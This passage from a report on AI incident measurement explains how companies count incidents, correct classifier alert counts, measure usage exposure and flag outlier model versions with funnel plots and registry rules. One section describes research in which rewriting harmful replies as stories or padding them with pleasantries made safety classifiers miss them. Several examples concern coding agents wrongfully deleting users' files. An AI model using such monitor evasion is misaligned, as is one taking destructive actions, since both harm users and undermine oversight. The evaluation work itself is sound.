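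This is partly because the services were new. Almost half were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software. One monitor in the study raises an incident when more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour. It would not detect a wrongful deletion, because the command to delete the files succeeds. It was often users who reported invalid output from a model, but such output made up only 14.5% of the serious incidents that the researchers examined in detail. The rest were slow service, outages or failed deployments. The 38.3% figure therefore mostly concerns reliability, and it excludes incidents that neither people nor monitors noticed.

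A monitor can detect a problem without counting it. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an agent that takes food and drink orders in simulated conversations. In one batch, human reviewers found nine recurring problems, and the automatic check caught two of them. In another batch of 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 defects, but the check did not mark any of the conversations as failed.

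The AI model that judged the conversations had flagged many of the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about faults in the shopping cart or in how the agent confirmed orders. But it could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, and it filed 113 of the 114 notes under brand voice. The final pass-or-fail result did not use its scores. A conversation failed only if the agent crashed, did not respond or broke a fixed rule, so comparing versions by that result would have shown differences only in these failures.

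User complaints do not reliably make up for such gaps. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) estimated how often Pinterest users saw content that broke the site's rules, and found that these estimates correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. One reason the paper gives for low reporting is that people do not report content they went looking for. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for dangerous instructions and gets them is unlikely to complain.

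Mandatory reporting covers only incidents that meet a legal threshold. Under the EU AI Act, an incident must lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. Most of the hypothetical agent's wrongful deletions would probably not meet this threshold.

Companies can combine sources as long as they count each incident once and record who or what found it. If a new monitor starts in the same week as a new version, analysts can use that record to leave out the incidents that only the new monitor could have found.

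### False alerts

Suppose the company uses an automated classifier, an AI model that reads every session and raises an alert if it seems to contain a wrongful deletion. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real incidents it catches, and its *specificity* is the share of incident-free sessions in which it correctly raises no alert. Let these be 80% and 99.99%, with 5 real incidents per million sessions. A million sessions then produce

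real alerts = 5 × 0.80 = 4

false alerts = 999,995 × 0.0001 ≈ 100

That makes about 104 alerts per million, of which 4 are real. Suppose a new version describes its file operations in more dramatic language, and the classifier mistakes more of them for incidents. If false alerts rise from 100 to 150 per million, the total rises to 154, a 48% increase in the apparent incident rate with no change in harm. A real deterioration would be much harder to see, because doubling the true rate to 10 per million would raise the total only from 104 to 108.

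Style affects classifiers in this way. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had an AI model rewrite replies as bullet points, news reports or stories, and then gave them to four safety classifiers. A human annotator gave the rewritten replies almost exactly the same harmfulness judgments as the originals had received. But the HarmBench classifier missed 36% of harmful replies when they were rewritten as stories, up from 12%. LLaMA Guard's false alerts rose by half, from 12% to 18% of safe replies, though that was only three more replies out of 50.

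Adding innocuous text before and after each reply had a larger effect, causing a third classifier, WildGuard, to miss every harmful reply. The researchers meant this as an attack, but a model version that naturally surrounds its answers with pleasantries might also trigger fewer alerts than it should.

### Correcting the alert count

If a company knows its classifier's error rates, it can work back from alerts to incidents. Let *p* be the share of sessions with an alert, θ (theta) the true share with an incident, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity. Alerts come from incidents that the classifier catches and from incident-free sessions that it gets wrong:

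*p* = θ × *Se* + (1 − θ) × (1 − *Sp*)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests:

θ = (*p* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this formula for AI models that grade other models. In the example, the numerator is 104 − 100 = 4 per million and the denominator is 0.7999, so θ is 5 per million, which matches the true rate.

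The correction can mislead when a company applies error rates measured on an old version to a new one. With 154 alerts and the old specificity, the formula gives 54 / 0.7999, or 67.5 incidents per million. This makes the new version look more than thirteen times as bad as the old one, whereas the raw alerts made it look about 1.5 times as bad.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) examined AI judges that marked two models' answers to biology questions and found that their error rates differed greatly between the models. When Fiedler applied the error rates measured on one model to both, the corrected comparison confidently ranked the wrong model higher. Fiedler recommends measuring a judge's errors separately for each model before deciding whether to use the same rates for both.

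For rare incidents, even separate measurement may be impractical. The estimate depends on the small difference between 104 and 100, so a slight error in the false-alert rate can make it badly wrong. If that rate were 110 per million but the company believed it was 100, the company would estimate 17.5 incidents per million. To measure the false-alert rate with a standard error of 1 per million, reviewers would have to check about 100 million incident-free sessions, but all six invented versions together have only 27.6 million. Zhang and colleagues point out that the formula also doesn't help with a check that never raises an alert, because the result is then zero or negative whatever the true incident rate is.

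It is usually better for staff to check the alerts. At 104 alerts per million sessions, version A's 12 million sessions would produce 1,248. Staff would confirm 48 and discard the rest, so a style that causes false alerts would waste their time without changing the confirmed incident rate. They would still not see incidents the classifier missed. If another version's style reduced the classifier's sensitivity from 80% to 60%, confirmed incidents would fall from 4 to 3 per million sessions, and the version would seem a quarter safer.

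### Reviewing a random sample

Reviewing sessions at random avoids the classifier's errors but requires reading far more sessions. In *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, Liu (2019) describes how YouTube estimates the share of videos that break its rules, and says that keeping the error to no more than 20% takes about 100 confirmed cases. At 5 incidents per million sessions, reviewers would need to read 20 million sessions to find that many.

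YouTube samples suspicious videos more often, then corrects for this by counting each confirmed case as 1 divided by its chance of selection, so a case with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten. Liu shows that the most efficient sampling rate is proportional to the square root of the probability that an item breaks the rules, so an item 100 times as likely to break them should be sampled ten times as often.

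The invented company could do something similar. Suppose version A deleted something in 60,000 sessions besides the 1,248 with alerts. The 12 incidents that the classifier missed must all be among these, since an incident requires a deletion. Reviewers check one in ten of these sessions and find one wrongful deletion, which counts as ten. The estimate is 48 + 10 = 58, close to the true 60. The method is unbiased, but it is still imprecise, because the estimate would have been 48 if they had found none and 68 if they had found two.

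A classifier's scores can guide this sampling without deciding what counts as an incident, as they do in Pinterest's system. If the scores become less accurate, Dobi and colleagues expect wider error margins but no systematic bias. An AI model labels the sampled items, and people check a random subset of its labels, which should reveal any change in the labeling model's error rates. To use the same check here, the company would have to examine the subset separately for each version.

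### Delays, publicity and duplicates

Reports can arrive long after the event. Suppose an old version and a new one each caused 10 incidents in comparable use, the old one last year and the new one last month. If all the old version's reports have arrived but only 4 of the new one's, the new version will look 60% safer. Epidemiologists correct for this by nowcasting, which divides the reports received so far by the share that usually arrives within that time:

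estimated incidents = reports so far / expected share reported = 4 / 0.4 = 10

One more report would raise the estimate to 12.5, so the correction also magnifies random variation in the number of reports. It also assumes that people report the new version's incidents as quickly as the old one's. If a new release adds a "report a problem" button, reports will arrive sooner and the correction will make the version look worse than it is. A simpler method is to count only the reports that arrive within, say, 30 days of an incident, and leave out incidents less than 30 days old. This loses some reports but gives every version's incidents the same amount of time to be reported.

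Abraham and colleagues found a mean delay of 170 days between an autonomous-vehicle incident and the press reports about it. The curve they fitted to the delays has a median of only about 17 days, so some very late reports must account for much of the mean. Delays also change over time. For deepfakes, the median delay after 2021 was one day, whereas some incidents from before 2019 took years to be reported.

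Staff review can also cause delays. Liu warns that if reviewers take longer to confirm real violations than to dismiss false ones, a figure based on finished reviews will be too low. A company that publishes a new version's rate before its reviewers have caught up may therefore underestimate it.

Publicity usually makes a new version look worse, because journalists and users watch for its mistakes. It can even make incidents seem to rise while they fall. In October 2023, the self-driving car company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions in California's records fell to almost none, from between six and eight a month. But the press reported more incidents across the industry in the next six months than in the previous six, though the difference was not statistically significant.

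Duplicates exaggerate such surges. The 75 vehicle incidents had 565 press reports, or more than seven each on average, so if reports were counted instead, a few famous crashes would make up most of the total. Under the AI Incident Database's guide, editors stop and check when an event may already be in the database. A company can spot duplicates more easily if each complaint includes a session identifier. Without one, two employees who report the same deletion by version E would raise its count from five to six and its rate from 10 to 12 per million. Merging complaints merely because they sound alike undercounts incidents, which favours versions that fail in the same way each time.

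### Press reports compared with California's records

California requires self-driving car collisions to be reported within ten days, so its records can be used to test incident counts based on press reports. Abraham and colleagues compared the 75 incidents that the AI Incident Database recorded between July 2014 and February 2025 with the state's collision reports from January 2019 onwards. The database recorded between 0 and 4 incidents a month, compared with between 0 and 22 collisions a month in the state's reports.

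The two series were only weakly correlated, at 0.123, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Shifting the press series by two months to allow for late reporting raised the correlation only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant. Delay was therefore not the main reason for the mismatch.

The researchers also tested whether a statistical model could identify a risk's stage from press data. They defined six phases, from no recorded incidents through rapid growth to rare and under control, and assigned each month to one by fixed rules based on the level and trend of incidents. The press and state data gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. A separate method for finding abrupt changes detected five in the state data, only two of which also appeared in the press data. It missed the change that followed Cruise's suspension.

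Abraham and colleagues concluded that models alone were inadequate, partly because press coverage was poor. The database also doesn't record miles driven, so no model could use it to tell whether incidents rose because driving became more dangerous or because there was more of it. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the press data included incidents outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision. But a company or regulator with only press reports would have the same mixture.

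The researchers propose that experts interpret the data with the help of models. As an example, they read the incident reports themselves and picked out three turning points: Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. This is weak evidence that experts do better, because the researchers had analysed the state's records in the same paper and no independent panel repeated the exercise. The turning points also concern how many cars were on the road, so they do not show whether any company's software had become safer.

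## Measuring how much each version is used

Chatbots and coding agents have no single obvious measure of use comparable to a self-driving car's mileage. After counting each version's incidents, a company still has to decide what counts as exposure and measure how much each version had. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that evaluators should define exposure at the start, as part of what they are trying to measure, rather than correct for it afterwards.

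### Choosing a unit

The best unit is usually the one closest to an opportunity for the harm in question.

| Unit | Harm it suits | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | A bad reply that any request could produce, such as hateful content | Some versions make more requests to do the same job |
| Tokens | Errors that can occur anywhere in a long text, such as invented citations | Wordier answers or longer reasoning |
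| Conversations | Harm that builds up over many replies, such as encouraging a delusion | Some conversations are hundreds of times longer than others |
| Users | Harm to a person over months, such as emotional dependence | Heavy and light users count equally |
| Completed tasks | Faulty work, such as code that fails after delivery | Abandoned tasks drop out |
| Agent-hours | Damage by agents that run unattended | A faster version does more in an hour |
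| Tool calls | Harmful actions with a tool, such as wrongful deletions | Needless calls dilute the rate |
| Miles | Road collisions | Motorway and city miles count equally |

An agent that deletes a customer's database halfway through a task will probably never finish that task. If the company counts only completed tasks, this one adds an incident but no exposure, so counting tasks started is safer.

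The choice of unit can reverse a ranking. Suppose two more invented versions, P and Q, each caused 20 wrongful deletions:

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 20 | 20 |
| Requests | 10 million | 4 million |
| Tasks | 1 million | 2 million |
| Incidents per million requests | 2 | 5 |
| Incidents per million tasks | 20 | 10 |

Q looks 2.5 times as bad as P per request, but P looks twice as bad as Q per task. The two rates are linked:

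incidents per task = incidents per request × requests per task

P makes ten requests per task and Q makes two, so P's rate per task is 2 × 10 = 20 and Q's is 5 × 2 = 10. Customers should care more about the rate per task, because splitting a job into more requests doesn't make it safer. But P may get bigger jobs, and analysts would then have to adjust for job size. The company should choose its main unit before anyone sees the incident counts, or it will be tempted to pick the one that favours its newest version.

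Token counts are often the easiest usage data to get because providers bill by the token, but they measure computing work more than opportunities for harm. XAGI Labs' *OpenRouter's State of AI* reports that input tokens quadrupled and output tokens tripled on the OpenRouter gateway in 2025, mainly because of programming. If the average request becomes four times as long while incidents per request stay the same, the incident rate per token falls by 75%. A version that reasons at length before answering would look safer for the same reason.

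Total use is also a poor denominator when only some uses could have led to the harm. Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic usage data shows economic divide* (2025) puts computer and mathematical tasks at 36% of use for Anthropic's Claude and less than 8% for ChatGPT. Counting wrongful file deletions per user would therefore make ChatGPT look safer partly because most of its users never give it access to their files.

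### Who has the figures

A developer that runs its own chatbot can log which model version produced each reply. If customers reach the same model through a cloud host, the host has the logs. For example, Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to many companies' models through its Bedrock service. AWS copies each developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so AWS says developers cannot see Bedrock's logs or customers' prompts and replies.

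Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access to two of its models on Bedrock, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. However, AWS's *Data retention* states that AWS keeps the prompts and replies for up to 30 days and does any review itself, without sharing them with Anthropic. AWS's June 2026 wording still allowed it to share data with developers for certain models. A host could give developers daily totals by version without sharing any text, but a developer could not use those totals to check whether a reported incident matched a real session.

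Companies that build applications on these models know things that the developer and host can't see, such as how many tasks users started and how those tasks ended. In the example of P and Q, P looks better per request and Q looks better per task, but the host might know only the number of requests.

Nobody knows how much each version of a model is used once its weights can be downloaded. One person can copy a file to a thousand machines and run it for years without telling the publisher. For deepfake tools, Abraham and colleagues estimated the number of active installations from GitHub stars, which users of the code-sharing site use to bookmark projects, and reduced the total over time to account for older installations falling out of use. This may give a rough trend for a whole class of tools. It is too imprecise for comparing two versions, because a project's stars can include people who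 never run it and leave out people who run it every day.

### What companies publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose. The average score for usage data was 25%, and no company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model. Writer and IBM, which sell mainly to businesses, scored highest, at 100% and 80%. But both reported that they lacked usage information from the customers who deploy their models, and the index gives credit to a developer that admits it lacks information and names who has it. A high score therefore doesn't mean an outsider could calculate an incident rate.

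Usage disclosures about individual models are usually shares or token counts. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it was retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but it did not give the number of users. The figure also excludes use through OpenAI's API, where GPT-4o remained available.

The share of users on a given model can change quickly after a release. In August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the share of free users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of paying Plus users from 7% to 24% (Willison, 2025). Using the old share to estimate how many Plus users were exposed to reasoning models would have made the number of incidents per exposed user appear more than three times too high.

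Google has published a usage total for one model, Gemini 4 Neon. The model had processed 100 trillion tokens through Google's API by 4 December 2026, less than three weeks after its release, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026). This total would represent 10 billion requests if the average request used 10,000 tokens, but only 1 billion if it used 100,000, so an incident rate per request calculated from it could be wrong by a factor of ten. EconoTimes also gives a figure from an application maker, the search company Perplexity, which used 157 billion Neon tokens on 4 December.

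OpenRouter publishes token counts by named model, which are closer to the data needed to compare versions, but its customers are not typical. In June 2026, DeepSeek V4 Flash ranked first on OpenRouter, with 4.63 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ranked thirteenth. NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek To MiniMax* presented this ranking as global usage. Business Standard's *AI Assistant Market* cites estimates by the research firm Sensor Tower that ChatGPT had 1.11 billion monthly users in May 2026, more than Gemini and Claude combined. Few of those people would have reached ChatGPT through OpenRouter. OpenRouter's counts are therefore a sound denominator only for incidents that happened on OpenRouter.

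Sensor Tower's estimates cover whole products, not individual versions, but they can still help distinguish growth in use from a higher incident rate. Claude's monthly users rose from an estimated 60 million in December 2025 to 245 million in May 2026, so incident reports could have quadrupled in those five months with no change in the rate per user.

### Sharing figures without exposing users or trade secrets

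A company can count conversations without reading them. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic. According to the commentator Buteau, it used only metadata, such as the model, the provider, the time, the number of tokens, the billing location and whether the request involved tools. Counts can still expose a customer if very few customers use a version, so a company might merge small groups or leave them out.

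Companies may also want to hide their sales volumes from competitors. They could publish only rates, but readers would not know whether a rate of 10 per million came from five incidents or five hundred. If a company also publishes the number of incidents, anyone can divide it by the rate to calculate how much the version was used.

A better compromise is to publish each version's incident count and its share of total use. In the invented data set, D had 19 of the 147 incidents and 7.2% of the sessions. If every version had the same incident rate, D would have had about 11 incidents. Outsiders could see that D had more than that, and judge whether chance might explain the difference, without learning that the company handled 27.6 million sessions. They could not calculate the absolute rate, which the company might need to give a regulator in confidence.

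### Estimating exposure from partial evidence

Mengesha and colleagues propose a procedure for outsiders who have only partial figures. The analyst starts with a monitoring question in four parts: the subject at risk (S), the opportunity for harm (O), the risk event to count (R) and the timeframe (T). The general form is "Among S that O, how many R per T?" For the coding agent, the question might be "Among sessions with version D in which the agent had permission to delete files, how many per month included a confirmed wrongful deletion?" The subject and opportunity together define the exposure.

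The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods, using the best of four tiers of evidence:

| Tier | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | An authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports |
| 2 | A combination of partial sources |
| 3 | A plausible range from experts |
| 4 | None: the analyst abstains |

Analysts should abstain if experts cannot agree or if their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. For example, Mengesha and colleagues could not classify wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition. They knew of a handful of documented cases a year and about 60,000 searches by seven federal agencies, but had no systematic count of searches by state and local police, who make most of them. Deliberate attacks are also hard to classify, because attackers do not disclose their attempts and victims rarely report failed ones.

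If both trends are clear enough, they place the risk in one of four classes:

| | Harm per unit of exposure rising | Harm per unit of exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure falling | Concentrating | Receding |

These classes describe only the direction of change, so a "mitigating" risk can still harm more people each year, as in the self-harm case.

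The analyst also gives each estimate an uncertainty factor, *u*. If the estimate is *X*, the true value has a 95% chance of lying between *X*/*u* and *X* × *u*. With *u* = 1.5, an estimate of 12 million gives a range of 8 to 18 million. A program draws random values from these ranges many times and classifies each draw, treating changes of less than about 5% as flat. The analyst has to choose *u* by judgement, so the resulting percentages are no more objective than that choice.

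The reported weights are also easy to misread. For chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues used factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, which make the failure rate fall in about 82% of draws and rise in about 14%. The program subtracts the second figure from the first, divides the resulting 68% or so among the four classes, and leaves the rest unclassified. The reported weight of 58.6% for "mitigating" is therefore well below the share of draws in which the rate fell.

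### The self-harm and vehicle cases

No public source counts the conversations in which Americans seek support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number from several sources. They started with ChatGPT's weekly users, who grew from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. They counted 18% of these users as American and scaled up by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to cover other chatbots, which gave 34 million weekly US users at the start of the period and 243 million at the end. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied that share to every chatbot and added up the months to get the yearly totals of 4 million and 12 million conversations.

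Many of these steps could be wrong, but most such errors would hardly affect the estimated fall in the failure rate from 60% to 33%. Mengesha and colleagues calculated the number of failures by multiplying the number of conversations by the share of bad replies, so dividing failures by conversations gives back that share. If the 0.15% should have been 0.3%, failures and exposure would both double and the rate would stay the same. Better exposure data would therefore mainly improve the estimate of how many people were affected.

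Their vehicle case is stronger because the incident counts and mileage come from separate sources. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, recorded 537 incidents involving automated driving systems in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, mostly property damage. Several companies may report the same crash, so the counts can include duplicates. Mengesha and colleagues used an industry association's estimates to calculate about 57 million miles for 2024, or 9.4 incidents per million miles.

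The association had no mileage figure for the whole of 2025, so it used milestones announced by Waymo, the largest operator, to estimate that Waymo's cars had driven about 170 million miles in total by December. To scale this to the industry, it used two estimates of Waymo's share, 49% and 68%, and averaged the results. This gave about 187 million miles for 2025 and a rate of about 5.4 incidents per million miles. The association gave "mitigating" a weight of 91%.

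The 49% is Waymo's share of miles, and the 68% is its share of crash reports. The two shares would match only if Waymo's cars had as many reported crashes per mile as its competitors' cars, which an analyst might be trying to find out. The 2025 rate would be roughly 4.4 using 49% alone and 7.5 using 68% alone. The rate falls either way, by anywhere from about 20% to 53%.

Even this much driving provides little evidence about the worst crashes. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* notes that it takes hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate a difference in rare, severe outcomes. The whole US industry drove fewer than 200 million miles in 2025, across several companies and many software versions.

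Comparing incidents with use can mislead when the two measures cover different things, as one broader comparison shows. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that an index of AI use rose substantially faster than an index of incidents, and that this result held up under extensive sensitivity tests. But the report is mainly about business agents, while its usage index consists mostly of consumer figures and its incident index mixes actual harm with blocked misuse and lawsuits. The result does not show that business agents became safer, because the growth may have been in consumer use.

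### How errors in exposure affect rates and trends

If a company records only a share *b* of a version's true exposure but all of its incidents, then

measured rate = true rate / *b*

A company that fails to count 20% of sessions has *b* = 0.8, so it overstates the incident rate by 25%. Collecting more data reduces chance variation but not this error, so the overstated rate can look more convincing as its margin of error narrows.

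Such an error can create or remove a flag. If version D really had 3 million sessions instead of 2 million, its expected count would be 15 instead of 10, and the probability of 19 or more incidents by chance would be about 18% instead of less than 1%.

Trends are less vulnerable if the bias is stable. For one version in two periods,

measured change = (true rate 2 / true rate 1) × (*b*1 / *b*2)

so the bias cancels out when *b* is the same in both. It rarely cancels between versions. Suppose A and D both have a true rate of 5 per million, but the company's log covers 90% of A's sessions and only 60% of D's, because more of D's customers use a cloud host. A then appears to have a rate of 5.6 and D a rate of 8.3, which is 50% higher. If D's true rate later doubles and the log still covers 60% of its sessions, the measured rate also doubles, to 16.7. The company would be wrong about D's level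 but right about its change.

Mengesha and colleagues rely on this property when they prefer trends to absolute figures, and they note that the method of measurement must stay the same. Their vehicle case doesn't fully meet that condition, because the 2024 mileage came from the industry association and the 2025 mileage came mostly from Waymo. In the self-harm case, ChatGPT's share of chatbot use fell from about 80% to 60%, so any error in applying its figures to other chatbots mattered more in the second year.

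New AI versions are especially likely to break the condition, because they may start in the developer's own product and reach cloud hosts weeks later. If the log's coverage of D fell from 60% to 40% as customers moved to a host, D's measured rate would rise from 8.3 to 12.5 even if the agent hadn't changed. The company can prevent this by recording the channel of every session and calculating the rate using only sessions and incidents from channels it logs in full.

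## Comparing one version with the others

Once the invented company has counted incidents and measured use for every version, it can test whether version D's rate of 9.5 wrongful deletions per million sessions is higher than chance would explain. The methods for doing this come mostly from health care, where regulators and registries use them to compare hospitals and implants. In *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, Spiegelhalter (2011) expects them to be useful wherever an organisation has large amounts of operational data on comparable units.

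HQIP's *Detection and Management of Outliers* (2017), a guide for UK clinical audits, covers batches of data from a defined period and excludes continuous monitoring. The calculations below likewise suit a single comparison, such as one at the end of a quarter. A company that repeats them every week will get more false flags unless it uses methods designed for repeated testing.

### Choosing the peer group

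A peer group should contain versions that do the same kind of work in the same period, with incidents counted in the same way. A version that only drafts emails shouldn't be grouped with coding agents, because it can't delete a database. Versions in the same group may still differ in their customers and tasks, and those differences need a separate adjustment.

*Benchmarking survival outcomes* distinguishes two kinds of benchmark, an external target and the average of the group. A group average can't reveal a fault that every member shares. If all six versions deleted data in 50 of every million sessions, none of them would stand out. Hip implants also have an external target, which *Risk-adjusted CUSUM control charts for shared frailty survival models* (Begun, Kulinskaya and MacGregor, 2019) gives as a failure rate below 5% at ten years.

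Joint replacement registries differ on what to compare an implant with. *Identification of implant outliers in joint replacement registries* (de Steiger, Hallstrom and colleagues, 2023) found that most use all implants of the same class, while Sweden's knee registry compared every implant with one reference model. The paper suggests that a group of the best performers may be a more appropriate comparison.

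Some of the best performers have low rates only by chance, so using them for comparison can set the standard too low. Version B has the lowest rate of the invented versions with substantial use, at 4.5 per million, but a version with a true rate of 5 would do at least that well about 30% of the time. If the company used B as its standard, D's rate would be 2.1 times the standard instead of 1.9, enough to cross a threshold of "twice the normal rate".

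If an AI company drops retired versions from the peer group, the standard rate may fall, and a current version could then be flagged without getting any worse. Australia's joint registry made a similar choice in its 2025 report, limiting almost all its analyses to implants still in use in 2024. *Lay Summary* (Lewis, Gill and colleagues, 2025) notes that this makes the results for each class look better, because many older designs performed worse.

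### Why a version should not help set its own standard

Including D's incidents in the average raises the rate that the company compares D with. All six versions together have 5.33 incidents per million sessions. At that rate, D's expected count is 10.7 and its ratio is 1.78. The other five versions have 128 incidents in 25.6 million sessions, or exactly 5 per million, which gives D a ratio of 1.9. The probability of D having at least this many incidents by chance is 1.3% at the first rate and 0.7% at the second.

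The effect grows with the version's share of use. If *r* is the ratio of its rate to the rate of the others, and *s* is its share of all exposure, then

ratio to the whole group = *r* / (1 + *s*(*r* − 1))

If a version has half of all sessions and double the others' incident rate, the ratio of its rate to the whole group's is only 2 / 1.5 = 1.33. This ratio can never exceed 1/*s*, where *s* is the version's share of use, because no version can have more than 100% of the incidents. A version with half the use can therefore never have more than twice the whole group's rate. This limit is a serious weakness for AI, since a new default version can receive most of a company's traffic within weeks.

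Two bad versions can also make each other harder to detect, because each raises the normal rate used to judge the other. Begun and colleagues avoided this when they tested a method on two hip implants already known to have failed often. They calculated the normal failure rate without either manufacturer's cups and heads, which left 113,772 operations, and then tested the two implants separately. A company usually doesn't know in advance which versions are bad, but it can test each version against the others, remove any that it flags, and recalculate the rate for the rest. Leaving out both D and E gives a normal rate of 4.9 per million, so the rate hardly changes in this case.

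### Expected counts and exact probabilities

The company can now calculate each version's expected count and incident ratio:

expected count = exposure × peer group's rate

incident ratio = observed incidents / expected count

D's ratio is 19 / 10 = 1.9, and E's is 5 / 2.5 = 2.0.

The next step is to find how often an ordinary version would have at least as many incidents as the company observed. If *O* is the observed count and μ the expected count, this probability, the one-sided *p*-value, is

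*p* = 1 − [P(0) + P(1) + … + P(*O* − 1)]

where each P(*k*) comes from the Poisson formula. For E, the probabilities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 incidents are 0.082, 0.205, 0.257, 0.214 and 0.134. They add up to 0.891, so five or more incidents have a probability of about 0.11. The results for all six versions, at 5 per million, are:

| Version | Observed | Expected | Incident ratio | *p* | Upper 95% limit | Upper 99.8% limit |
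|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 76 | 85 |
| B | 36 | 40 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 53 | 61 |
| C | 27 | 25 | 1.08 | 0.37 | 35 | 42 |
| D | 19 | 10 | 1.90 | 0.007 | 17 | 21 |
| E | 5 | 2.5 | 2.00 | 0.11 | 6 | 9 |
| F | 0 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 4 |

Version E has the highest ratio, but an ordinary version of its size would have five or more incidents about one time in nine. Version D's ratio is slightly lower, but the evidence that its incident rate is abnormal is much stronger.

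The *p*-value of 0.007 means that an ordinary version with D's exposure would have 19 or more incidents 0.7% of the time. It is not the probability that D is ordinary, which also depends on how common bad versions are.

The calculation treats the rate of 5 per million as known exactly, although it is estimated from 128 incidents and could be somewhat high or low by chance. The company can allow for this by treating the total of 147 incidents as fixed. D had 7.2% of the sessions, so if the rates were equal, each incident would have a 7.2% chance of being D's. The binomial distribution then gives a 1.0% probability that D would have 19 or more of the 147. This second calculation needs only incident counts and shares of use, so outsiders could do it too.

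### Funnel plots

A funnel plot puts all the comparisons on one chart. The horizontal axis is the expected count, the vertical axis is the incident ratio, and each version is a point. A horizontal line at 1 marks the peer group's rate. Curved limits above and below the line show how far from 1 an ordinary version's ratio would usually fall by chance. The limits are far apart on the left, where expected counts are small, and close together on the right.

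Analysts usually draw two pairs of limits, at 95% and 99.8%. An ordinary version should exceed the upper 95% limit at most 2.5% of the time and the upper 99.8% limit at most 0.1% of the time. With 0.5 incidents expected, a version can have a ratio of 4 without crossing the upper 95% limit, but with 60 expected, that limit is a ratio of 1.27. Version D has 19 incidents, which is above its upper 95% limit of 17 but below its upper 99.8% limit of 21. The other five versions are inside both pairs of limits.

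In *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance*, Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2023) call a result beyond the first limit an alert and one beyond the second an alarm. D would get an alert. For a hospital, an alert is a warning that its standards may be slipping, whereas an alarm might lead to a review.

Counts are whole numbers, so no limit gives a false-alarm rate of exactly 2.5%. Seaton and Manktelow (2012), in *The probability of being identified as an outlier*, give the example of ten expected events, where the probability of more than 16 is 2.7% and the probability of more than 17 is 1.4%. They compared three common ways of setting limits for hospital death counts, with up to 50 deaths expected. The median probability that an ordinary hospital would exceed the upper 95% limit was 3.0% with a normal approximation, 1.2% with so-called exact confidence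 intervals and 2.0% with limits calculated directly from Poisson probabilities.

The choice of method could decide whether a version is flagged. With ten incidents expected, the three upper limits are 16.2, 18.4 and 17, so a version with 18 incidents would exceed the first and third limits but not the second. Version D is outside the limits under all three methods. Seaton and Manktelow recommend the direct Poisson limits, which the table above uses, because those limits match what people think a funnel plot shows.

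### The implant registries' rules

Joint registries have had to turn such calculations into fixed rules. Of the 36 registries that de Steiger and colleagues examined, five publicly named implants that failed more often than they should, and three others identified them internally. The rules differ considerably, and applying them to the invented versions gives different answers:

| Registry | Initial rule | D | E |
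|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | More than twice the group's rate, and *p* below 0.05 | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| Switzerland | More than twice the group's rate | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| NJR, Level 1 | More than twice the group's rate, allowing for confidence intervals | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| NJR, Level 2 | 1.5 times the group's rate | Flagged | Flagged |
| Netherlands | Above the upper 99.8% funnel limit | Not flagged | Not flagged |

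The National Joint Registry (NJR) covers England, Wales, Northern Ireland, the Isle of Man and Guernsey. At Level 2 it sends the manufacturer a warning letter, and at Level 1 it also reports the implant to the medical regulator. According to NJR (2024), 18 brands of knee implant were at Level 1, based on data up to December 2023.

Australia's rule has the clearest wording. *Safety notices and registry outlier data measure different aspects of safety* (Hoogervorst, Ren and colleagues, 2024) quotes it as a revision rate more than twice the group's, together with a significant Poisson probability. (A revision is a repeat operation to remove, replace or add part of the implant.) *Data Resource Profile* (Zhou, Wall and colleagues, 2025) describes the threshold as twice the class median. The median of the six invented rates is 5.2 per million, so that threshold would not flag D or E either.

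D easily meets Australia's requirement for statistical significance, but its rate is just short of the required size. E's rate is exactly twice the comparison rate, but the rule requires more than twice, and the difference isn't significant. One more deletion would give E a ratio of 2.4 and a *p*-value of 0.042, enough for the rule to flag it. D would need two more deletions to be flagged, although the evidence against it is far stronger.

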